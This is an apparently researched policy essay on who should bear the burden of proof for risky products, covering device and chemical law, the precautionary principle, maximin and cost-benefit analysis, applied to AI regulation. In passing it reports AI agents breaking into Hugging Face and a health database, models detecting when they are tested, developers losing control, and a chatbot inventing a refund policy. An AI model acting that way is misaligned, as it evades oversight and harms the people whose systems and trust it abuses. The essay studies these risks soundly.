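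### Medical devices and proof by similarity

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the market without the kind of trial a drug needs. Under section 510(k) of the food and drug law, a maker can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

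The maker bears the burden of proof here too, but the claim is much easier to establish. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval. The shorter review makes sense for the hundredth model of a blood pressure cuff, but less so when the predicate is itself unproven. Congress let devices from before 1976 serve as predicates without requiring anyone to test them first.

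A claim of similarity can also rest on a long chain of earlier devices. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal-on-metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared without a clinical trial. About one patient in eight needed another operation within five years, and the company recalled the implant in 2010. Researchers later traced the company's claim back through 95 earlier devices. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. The FDA kept it and has since tightened parts of it.

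The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and the great majority had also come through 510(k). In 2018, the FDA authorized software that alerts specialists to a suspected stroke on a brain scan. The software had no suitable predicate, so it went through a separate process for new kinds of device, and competitors could then use it as their predicate. Two such programs can have the same intended use but fail on different patients if their makers trained them on scans from different hospitals. To judge whether the newer program works, a reviewer therefore needs its test results, not just a list of features it shares with the older one.

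Software also changes after it goes on sale. Since 2022, American law has let a maker get advance permission for specified updates by submitting a plan that describes each change and how the maker will test it. If the maker stays within the plan, it doesn't have to apply again for those updates.

All of this depends on the intended use. If a company sells a chatbot for general conversation and makes no medical claims, the chatbot will usually fall outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

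### Chemicals with and without data

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 industrial chemicals were already in use, and companies could go on selling them without any new tests. Before making a new chemical, a company had to notify the EPA, but it did not have to run safety tests. If the agency took no action within 90 days, the company could begin production. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data.

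The EPA could order tests, but in most cases only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, so it needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide it. In almost three decades, it required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. Companies also had little reason to test voluntarily.

The EPA could lose in court even when its evidence was strong. It spent about ten years building a case against asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, and in 1989 it banned most asbestos products. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban.

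The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the law required the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and they held that the EPA had not properly examined the alternatives between doing nothing and a ban. They also looked at the products one by one. For some, the agency's figures implied spending more than $70 million for each life saved, and the court remarked that toothpicks killed more people than banning those products would save. The EPA's argument was reasonable for asbestos as a whole, but it failed because the agency had to prove it separately for pipes, shingles and roof coatings. The agency didn't complete another ban under that part of the law until after Congress rewrote it.

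The 2016 revision dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and let the EPA order tests without first showing a risk. For a new chemical, the agency now has to reach a decision before production starts, and if it has too little information, it must restrict or block the chemical until it has more. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. The revision also caused delays. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. Some delay is unavoidable if the agency reviews chemicals at all, but a company with a harmless product still has to wait while an understaffed agency works through its backlog.

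The European Union changed the default for old and new chemicals at the same time. Under REACH, its main chemicals law since 2007, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger volumes. The law's slogan is "no data, no market". By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Makers of the same substance must share the results of animal tests, which saves money and reduces the number of animals used.

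REACH is stricter about making companies submit safety data than about making them prove that a substance is safe. Registration doesn't mean that a regulator has found the substance safe, and authorities who want to ban one usually have to show an unacceptable risk. A company needs permission for each use only if the substance is on a short list of especially worrying ones. The weakness is that a company can file poor data and keep selling. The law originally required officials to check only 5% of the files, but they found so many gaps that the EU raised the figure to 20%.

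REACH also removed a bias against new products. Under the earlier European rules, a company had to test a new chemical once it sold 10 kilograms a year, while about 100,000 older substances were exempt from routine testing. A company with a safer solvent therefore had to pay for tests that the maker of the old one had never paid for. REACH raised the limit for new chemicals to a tonne a year and applied it to old ones too, which made it easier to replace old chemicals with safer ones. Researchers have not established whether REACH increased or reduced innovation overall.

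### Benzene and the duty to show a significant risk

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the workplace limit for airborne benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence about workers exposed to less than 10 parts per million, so it reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe and chose the lowest limit that industry could manage.

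The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk. In its examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapor might well be. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this made workers bear the risk when the medical evidence was uncertain.

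OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the court's example of a risk that might be significant. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million. Two public health researchers later estimated that the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional leukemia deaths.

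The decision improved OSHA's evidence, since the agency had made no such estimate in 1978. It also helps keep regulators from regulating trivial risks. But the old limit stayed in force during those nine years, and the people breathing the benzene had no say in how long the proof should take.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The drug rules can't apply directly to a model that people use for tax advice, programming and companionship. Testing every use in a trial would be impossible, and testing a few would reveal little about the others. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that a general-purpose model can pose a threat through its underlying capabilities, whatever its intended use. The company therefore has to prove its case about particular dangers. For instance, it might have to show that its model doesn't help amateurs make a dangerous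 virus, but not that the model gives good tax advice, which customers can usually judge for themselves.

Testing for a danger can borrow a lot from drug trials, including comparison groups and outcomes fixed in advance. But a trial that is too small can easily miss a real effect. That tends to hurt a drug maker, which wants to find an effect, whereas it helps an AI developer, which wants to find no dangerous effect, unless the developer bears the burden of proof.

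Suppose 20 amateurs attempt a laboratory planning task with a model's help, and 20 others attempt it with only the internet. Four succeed in the first group and two in the second. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a developer might report that it found no evidence of danger. But the usual 95% confidence interval runs from a 12-point drop in the success rate to a 32-point rise. With a range that wide, the model goes on sale if a regulator has to prove that the rise is more than 15 points, and is held back if the developer has to prove that it is less. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range shrinks to between 7 and 13 points, which is enough for the developer to prove that the rise is below 15.

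Drug makers already run trials of this kind to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The FDA cautions that such trials rest on assumptions that the trials themselves can't check. If two drugs perform equally, both may have worked or both may have failed. Similarly, if amateurs do no better with a model than without it, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have known how to get the best out of it.

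There is no agreed equivalent of a standard trial for other dangers. Wasil and colleagues suggest some candidates. In one, a novice helps train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether its answers are right or merely look right to the novice. In another, developers have to predict how their model will behave in new situations, which is a fair test of whether they understand it. A further problem, which drug trials don't have, is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Nuclear and offshore operators, who can't run controlled trials of disasters either, use safety cases instead, and regulators of driverless cars issue permits in stages.

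AI developers will be tempted to rely on proof by similarity because they release new versions every few months. Such proof is reasonable for a small update, and advance permission for specified changes would suit AI models well. But if a regulator allows each version to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth update could be nearly seven times as risky as the original. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the developer to compare every version with the same reference.

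The chemical laws offer the most practical lesson, which is to let the regulator demand tests before it has any proof of danger. REACH shows that a law can do this without making the regulator approve every product, but also that someone has to check the files companies submit. A rule like the one in the Benzene case would be much harder for an AI regulator to meet than it was for OSHA. Scientists could count leukemia deaths among workers who had breathed benzene for years. A new model has no such record, and for the worst dangers, the aim of regulation is to prevent the harms that would create one.

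A law that covers only future models would also repeat the mistake of 1976. Companies could keep selling an old, poorly tested model while a safer replacement waited for approval.

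## Precautionary rules

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established the harm. Only some of these rules shift the burden of proof to companies, requiring them to show that their products are safe. For example, the EU based REACH, its chemicals regulation, on the precautionary principle, but European authorities usually still have to justify a ban.

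Legal writers generally trace the precautionary principle to *Vorsorge*, roughly "advance care", in German environmental law of the early 1970s. The principle spread quickly but did not become much clearer. Hayes, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2005), noted that Sweden and Denmark had adopted it in their environmental and health policies, but that lawyers still disagreed about what it meant and when it applied.

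### Three versions of the principle

Governments agreed on the most widely cited version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government may still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the remedy too expensive. Principle 15 also doesn't mention the burden of proof, so a regulator may still have to justify a restriction, though without having to establish the harm with certainty.

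Druzin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. What a developer has to prove would depend on the laws governments passed to meet that duty.

The Wingspread version does move the burden of proof. It came from a January 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causes and effects remain unproven, and says the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Campaigners thought the public had carried that burden for too long. According to a text that CalEPA (2016)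 published in an appendix, chemicals and companies often seem to have more rights than citizens.

Wingspread is also much broader than Rio because it isn't limited to serious damage or cost-effective measures. Read literally, it would require the proponent of any activity that threatens any harm to prove its case, but it doesn't specify the standard of proof. It does call for an open, democratic process that considers every alternative, "including no action". For an AI developer, that would presumably mean explaining why anyone needs the new model.

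In a communication of February 2000, the European Commission advised officials on how to apply the precautionary principle. It said they should keep measures proportionate to the level of protection they want, without aiming for zero risk. They should also treat similar risks alike and examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. The Commission advised them to treat the measures as provisional, review them as new data arrive, and make someone responsible for producing the data.

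The Commission treated the burden of proof as one of the tools officials could use. It noted that companies already had to prove the safety of products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides. For other products, officials could place the burden on the producer in a particular case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule.

An AI regulator following the Commission's advice might impose a one-year ban on a model controlling laboratory equipment while the developer runs an agreed trial. The developer has a reason to run the trial, since a good result could end the restriction. If the regulator were responsible for the trial but had no budget for it, the provisional restriction could last indefinitely.

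### The beef hormone dispute

The EU relied on the precautionary principle in a trade dispute over beef. It had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under WTO rules, a country may set stricter health standards than international ones if it bases them on a risk assessment. The EU argued that the precautionary principle was part of international law and that it supported the ban despite gaps in the evidence.

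In January 1998 the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, ruled on the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. It held that the precautionary principle did not override the requirement for a risk assessment and that the normal burden of proof applied. The United States and Canada first had to present enough evidence to create a presumption that the ban broke WTO rules, and the EU then had to rebut it. The Appellate Body said a lower panel had been wrong to place the burden on the EU from the start. It did not decide whether the principle had become a general rule of international law.

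The EU lost because most of its studies examined whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, while the ban concerned the residues in meat. One scientist estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The tribunal noted that the scientist had not studied those residues, and it declined to rely on one opinion that most of the other evidence contradicted.

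WTO rules contain a precautionary clause, which lets a country act provisionally on insufficient evidence if it seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU did not use this clause to defend its ban on hormone-treated beef, because it didn't consider the ban provisional. After losing the WTO case, the EU kept the ban, and the United States imposed 100% duties on about $117 million worth of European goods a year.

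Legislators who want AI developers to bear the burden of proof should therefore write that into the law. A preamble that endorses the precautionary principle probably won't be enough.

### Maximin and catastrophe avoidance

None of these versions specifies exactly how a regulator should choose between options. The simplest rule is maximin, under which the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under a milder rule, catastrophe avoidance, the regulator rejects any option whose chance of catastrophe is above a plausibility threshold, then chooses among the rest in the ordinary way.

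Suppose a company has built a medical model that is excellent at diagnosis but can also provide a lot of information about viruses. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its safeguards will fail and someone will use it to make a biological weapon. The regulator can allow the model for everyone, allow it only in hospitals, or withhold it. The table shows lives saved minus lives lost in a year.

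| Option | Safeguards hold (999 in 1,000) | Safeguards fail (1 in 1,000) | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +1,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 | +899 |
| Hospitals only | +200 | −2,000 | −2,000 | +198 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who maximizes expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability, releases the model to everyone. A regulator who follows maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. That regulator withholds the model, because the worst case is then zero lives lost, compared with 2,000 if it is released only to hospitals and 100,000 if it is released to everyone. A third regulator rules out any option with a plausible chance of catastrophe, counting 10,000 deaths as a catastrophe and any chance above 1 in 10,000 as plausible. This regulator rejects the full release and releases the model only to hospitals, which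 saves more lives on average than withholding it.

Under maximin, the probability of failure doesn't affect the decision. If the chance of failure fell to one in a billion, a regulator using maximin would still withhold the model and give up almost 1,000 lives a year. A regulator using expected value would release it to everyone at that probability, but only to hospitals if the chance of failure rose to 1%.

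Under catastrophe avoidance, the probability of failure matters only in whether it is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the regulator rejects the full release when the chance of failure is 1 in 9,000 and allows it when the chance is 1 in 11,000, although hardly any test could tell the two apart. The result may then depend on who has the burden of proof, because the developer probably can't show that the chance is below the threshold, and the regulator probably can't show that it is above.

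### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and the book *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle are paralyzing, because regulation also creates risks and they therefore forbid both an activity and its regulation. Long tests protect patients from a drug's side effects, but some patients may die waiting for the drug. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein accepted weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's, which only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

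Withholding the medical model looks safe in the table only because the table omits the risks of not having it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a natural pandemic that would kill 300,000 people without the model but 50,000 if hospitals had it. Withholding the model would then have the worst possible outcome of the three options, and a regulator using maximin would switch to releasing it only to hospitals. A regulator who avoids catastrophes would have to reject all three options, because each could plausibly end with more than 10,000 deaths.

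Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they notice some risks and neglect others. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, they dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign. If a chatbot helps a poisoner, newspapers will report it, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a medical model had been released a year earlier.

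The objection is strong against anyone who treats "don't release" as free of risk, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. A regulator who withholds a model this year can usually release it next year, although that won't help the people who died in the meantime. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### When precaution can guide a decision

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), replies that precautions have to be proportionate, and divides this requirement into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

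Requiring consistency removes the paralysis in the pandemic example. Withholding the model would prevent a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but it would add 250,000 deaths to another that is equally likely, so the regulator can't justify it consistently. Allowing the model only in hospitals adds no new catastrophe, since 50,000 people would die in the pandemic even if everyone had the model. Efficiency might then require the regulator to loosen the restriction, for example by letting vetted clinics use the model if that added little danger.

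In harder cases, every precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. Under Steel's approach, a regulator would then use a different version of the principle, perhaps with a higher plausibility threshold. This is sensible, but a regulator who can move the threshold after seeing the evidence can justify almost any decision. The regulator needs to fix the threshold before seeing the test results, for the same reason that drug companies specify a trial's outcome measures before it starts.

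Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, defended maximin itself in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), but only for a limited set of cases. Gardiner took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added the requirement that the outcomes be realistic:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
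- The other options have outcomes they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The medical model doesn't qualify, because the regulator has a probability and 1,000 lives a year is a lot to give up. A system that designs its own successors without supervision is a better candidate, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of losing control of it and the result could be human extinction. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey suggests that the danger is realistic enough to consider, although an opinion survey can't measure the risk.

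The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Healthy people in a rich country might give up faster AI progress without much regret, but someone with an incurable disease might not. It's far from obvious that others should decide for that person how little the gains matter.

Sunstein later accepted a limited role for maximin too, calling it a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive in some circumstances (*Maximin*, 2020). If the worst case is bad enough or likely enough, preventing it also maximizes expected value, so maximin adds nothing. It matters more when regulators can't assign probabilities, or when extreme outcomes are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest. Even then, Sunstein advised caution if preventing the disaster would be very costly or mean giving up the chance of a "miracle", an enormous and unlikely gain. People who work on AI often predict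 both miracles and disasters from the same systems.

Gardiner and Sunstein thus take fairly similar positions. Both allow maximin when nobody can estimate the probabilities and caution would not sacrifice too much. A developer can therefore argue against using maximin by producing a risk estimate good enough for the regulator to trust.

### The call for a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

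In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months, but Druzin and colleagues note that no pause took place. A pause of fixed length would also have ended whether or not anyone had learned how to control the models. The 2025 proposal instead makes a ban the default, and anyone who wants to lift it has to meet the conditions.

Those conditions are demanding. The statement doesn't define a broad consensus or name anyone to decide when scientists have reached one, so a fairly small group of doubters might keep the ban in force. Public buy-in is a separate requirement from safety evidence, so a developer could convince every scientist and still not get permission because voters didn't want to lose their jobs. There is a good argument for giving the public that choice, since it would live with the results, but that argument isn't about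 the burden of proof.

It's also hard to gather evidence about a system that nobody is allowed to build. Drug law handles a similar problem by letting companies test an unapproved drug on a small number of volunteers, under supervision. The statement, which is one sentence long, describes no such stage. A law based on it could allow supervised experiments on systems somewhat less capable than a superintelligence, but these would provide less evidence about superintelligence itself. If merely building a superintelligent system is dangerous, there may be no safe way to run the final test.

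The statement comes closer to meeting Gardiner's condition about gains than a ban on all AI would. Doctors and programmers could keep their current tools, and companies could keep improving them up to a point. But if superintelligence would bring the miracles Sunstein describes, the statement's ban would give up the largest gains.

### Asking a court to halt development

On November 12, 2026, the American nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to bar AI systems from directing research into such systems.

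The nonprofits want a precautionary result, but as plaintiffs they have to prove their case, normally by a preponderance of the evidence. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which private parties can use only if they have lost money or property. That requirement helps explain why they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

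They then have to show that the companies are doing something unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses humans at most kinds of thinking
- putting powerful models to use despite a risk of catastrophe
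- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers might lose control of

Hacking is probably the easiest of these to prove, because it has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and also cites an agent that got into an Australian government health database. But a judge could respond to such incidents with a much narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation during tests.

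For the larger dangers, the plaintiffs quote the companies themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These remarks make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei's figure is for the future of AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from these five companies, or how much would remain if they stopped and their competitors carried on.

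The nonprofit plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In California, a public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights, and courts decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the activity's usefulness. The companies can therefore argue that the benefits of AI justify its risks, even though the plaintiffs would rather talk only about the risks.

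If the nonprofits ask for a temporary order while the case continues, a California judge will consider how likely they are to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other. This test is close to the error-cost rule, and it may be the plaintiffs' best chance of an early halt. But judges are reluctant to forbid something because of a speculative harm, and lawyers were wary of suits to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case as of November 13.

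A victory would largely shift the burden of proof to the companies. A California court can lift an injunction when the facts change, but the companies would have to ask it to and show what had changed before they could go ahead.

Some states have asked for orders that would put a burden on OpenAI more directly. Claims Journal reports that eight states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. "Ensure" is close to a demand for certainty, and people disagree about which values count. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI could meet that demand much more easily, because it would have to accept an overseer but not necessarily prove that its models were safe. After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it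 had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

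## Cost-benefit analysis of widespread small benefits and rare disasters

Cost-benefit analysis, unlike maximin, accounts for how likely a disaster is, so an auditor can use it to weigh a small benefit to many people against a rare disaster.

Suppose an AI assistant has 100 million users, and each gains $50 a year from it, mostly in saved time. The total benefit is $5 billion a year. Each year there is also some chance that someone will use the assistant to cause a disaster that kills a million people.

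To compare the two, the auditor needs a value for a life. Economists usually get one from the small risks people accept for money. If workers want an extra $100 a year to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, 100,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. American government agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion.

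The benefit equals the expected loss when the yearly probability of the disaster is $5 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 1 in 2,000. If the true probability is below this break-even point, the assistant does more good than harm on average.

People regularly accept small risks of death for trivial reasons, which suggests that small conveniences can be counted against deaths, even if doing so may seem wrong. At $10 million a life, someone would pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying, which is roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles in the United States.

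### When nobody knows the probability

For a new AI system, honest estimates of the probability can differ enormously. Suppose the auditor finds five estimates equally believable:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | −$95 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | +$4 billion |
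| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | +$4.9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | +$4.99 billion |

The median estimate is 1 in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of $1 billion, and the assistant easily passes the cost-benefit test. It fails badly if we instead use the mean of the five expected losses, which is about $22 billion.

The mean is the right figure for the decision. If a regulator approved five assistants, one at each level of risk, together they would bring $25 billion in benefits and $111 billion in expected losses, although three of the five would be well worth having. Under a preponderance standard, the developer would still win, because there is a 60% chance that an assistant's benefits exceed its expected losses.

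The 1 in 100 estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the mean. Without it, the expected loss falls to $2.8 billion and the assistant passes. Low estimates affect the mean much less. If the auditor added two more, of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the mean loss would still be about $16 billion.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap between the median and the mean. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, while the means were above 10%.

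### When nobody knows how bad it could be

A disaster might also kill far more than a million people. The next table compares two possibilities that differ only for disasters with more than a million deaths.

| Deaths | Chance, thinner tail | Expected deaths | Chance, fatter tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 200 |
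| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1 in 250,000 | 400 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 1 in 1.25 million | 800 |
| **Total loss** | | **$1.1 billion** | | **$15 billion** |

The assistant passes the cost-benefit test with the thinner tail, where a disaster ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. It fails with the fatter tail because a disaster ten times larger is then only five times less likely, so the largest disasters contribute the most expected harm.

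The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unprecedented catastrophes tend to have fat tails. Weitzman reasoned that people learn about probabilities from experience, which includes few extreme events or none, so scientists can't be sure how widely outcomes vary. Once they allow for more variation than the data suggest, they must assign extreme outcomes a higher probability. Using 22 climate studies and an allowance for further feedbacks, Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, but called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

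Weitzman then combined fat tails with a standard assumption in economics that each further loss hurts more, without limit, as people get closer to having nothing. Together these imply that an extra dollar saved for the worst case has infinite expected value, a result Weitzman named the dismal theorem. Society should then give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping how bad the end of civilization would be, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Weitzman concluded that analysts who leave out the tail bear the burden of proof and must explain why it doesn't matter.

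William Nordhaus, another climate economist, qualified this claim in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He showed that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. It also has absurd consequences. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, society would have to pay even if the chance of a hit were one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus examined economic declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to hold at normal levels of risk aversion.

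Nordhaus's reply shows that the loss is not infinite. If the assistant killed all 8 billion people on Earth, the loss at $10 million a life would be $80 quadrillion, which is enormous but finite. His historical data are less convincing, because a record of national economies can't include a human extinction. A finite tail can still determine the outcome, as it does in the table. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and the two economists don't differ much on those ideas. Weitzman also lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among the reasons to pay attention to tails.

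Nordhaus also offers a practical test of how much the tail matters. Suppose officials decide how far from a fault line people may build by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They should repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The tail matters little if the distance soon stops changing, but the decision depends on it if the distance keeps growing. An auditor can do the same with the fatter tail in the table. If the analysis stops at disasters that kill 10 million people, the expected loss is $3 billion and the assistant passes. Including disasters that kill 100 million raises the expected loss to $7 billion, and the assistant fails.

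There is only weak evidence about rare, extreme losses from AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, suggests that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use but potentially more expensive. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Two disputes can't establish a trend, and neither resembles a catastrophe, but insurers need to know how likely and how large extreme losses are because rarer and larger losses force them to hold more capital.

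### What an auditor should report

An auditor who writes only that "the benefits outweigh the risks" has told the regulator very little. A useful report has three parts:

- **The break-even probability**, with the benefit and the loss behind it. For the assistant, this is 1 in 2,000 a year.
- **The full range of estimates**, with their sources and their mean. Here they run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, with a mean of 1 in 450. The report should also give the range for the number of deaths.
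- **The assumption that decides the sign**, and how far it would have to move to change the result.

The auditor changes one input at a time to find the deciding assumption. The assistant would pass if each user gained more than $222 a year instead of $50, if a life were valued at less than $2.25 million, or if the disaster killed fewer than 225,000 people. It would also pass if the 1 in 100 estimate had less than about 2.3% of the weight instead of 20%, with the rest shared equally among the other estimates.

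New evidence is most likely to change that last input. A developer with the burden of proof can therefore stop refining its estimate of the benefits and look for evidence that the probability is far below 1 in 100. It could also add safeguards. If these cost little and cut every estimate of the probability by more than about 78%, the assistant would pass whichever estimate was right.

### Benefits that users would have had anyway

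The $50 should measure how much better off people are than they would be without the assistant. If users would otherwise choose a rival product worth $45 a year to them, the gain is $5 each, or $500 million in total. The break-even probability then drops to 1 in 20,000, and the assistant fails the cost-benefit test even on the median estimate. A developer's revenue can be an even more misleading measure of benefit, since a company can earn billions of dollars by winning over a competitor's customers while leaving them barely better off.

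The same correction matters for the economy as a whole. Houlden (2024) extends an economic model called *The AI Dilemma* to allow for growth that would happen without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk. Whether to subtract the risks that rivals would create anyway is a separate dispute, but an auditor who subtracts the benefits that would happen anyway should at least report how the same correction would change the risks.

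### Risks to people who gain nothing

If the disaster struck at random among the world's 8 billion people, only about one victim in 80 would be a user. Even if the disaster's probability were 1 in 100, each person's share of the expected loss would be $12.50 a year. A user who gains $50 would still be $37.50 ahead, while everyone else would lose $12.50.

Users who thought only of themselves would want the assistant unless the probability of disaster was above 1 in 25, but for society as a whole the limit is 1 in 2,000. Strong demand for a product is therefore poor evidence that its benefits exceed its risks. The developer's willingness to release it is also poor evidence, because the developer, like each user, bears only a tiny part of the loss. Jones describes these external costs of AI companies' decisions as "huge" and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

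Economists often defend a project that harms some people by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. That argument works badly for a disaster that kills many people, because the dead can't be compensated and no company could pay their families $10 trillion. An auditor should therefore report the total gains and losses, and also break them down by users and non-users. They should also use the same value of life everywhere, since a lower value for poorer countries would make the same number of deaths count as a smaller loss there.

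### Harms that nobody can reverse

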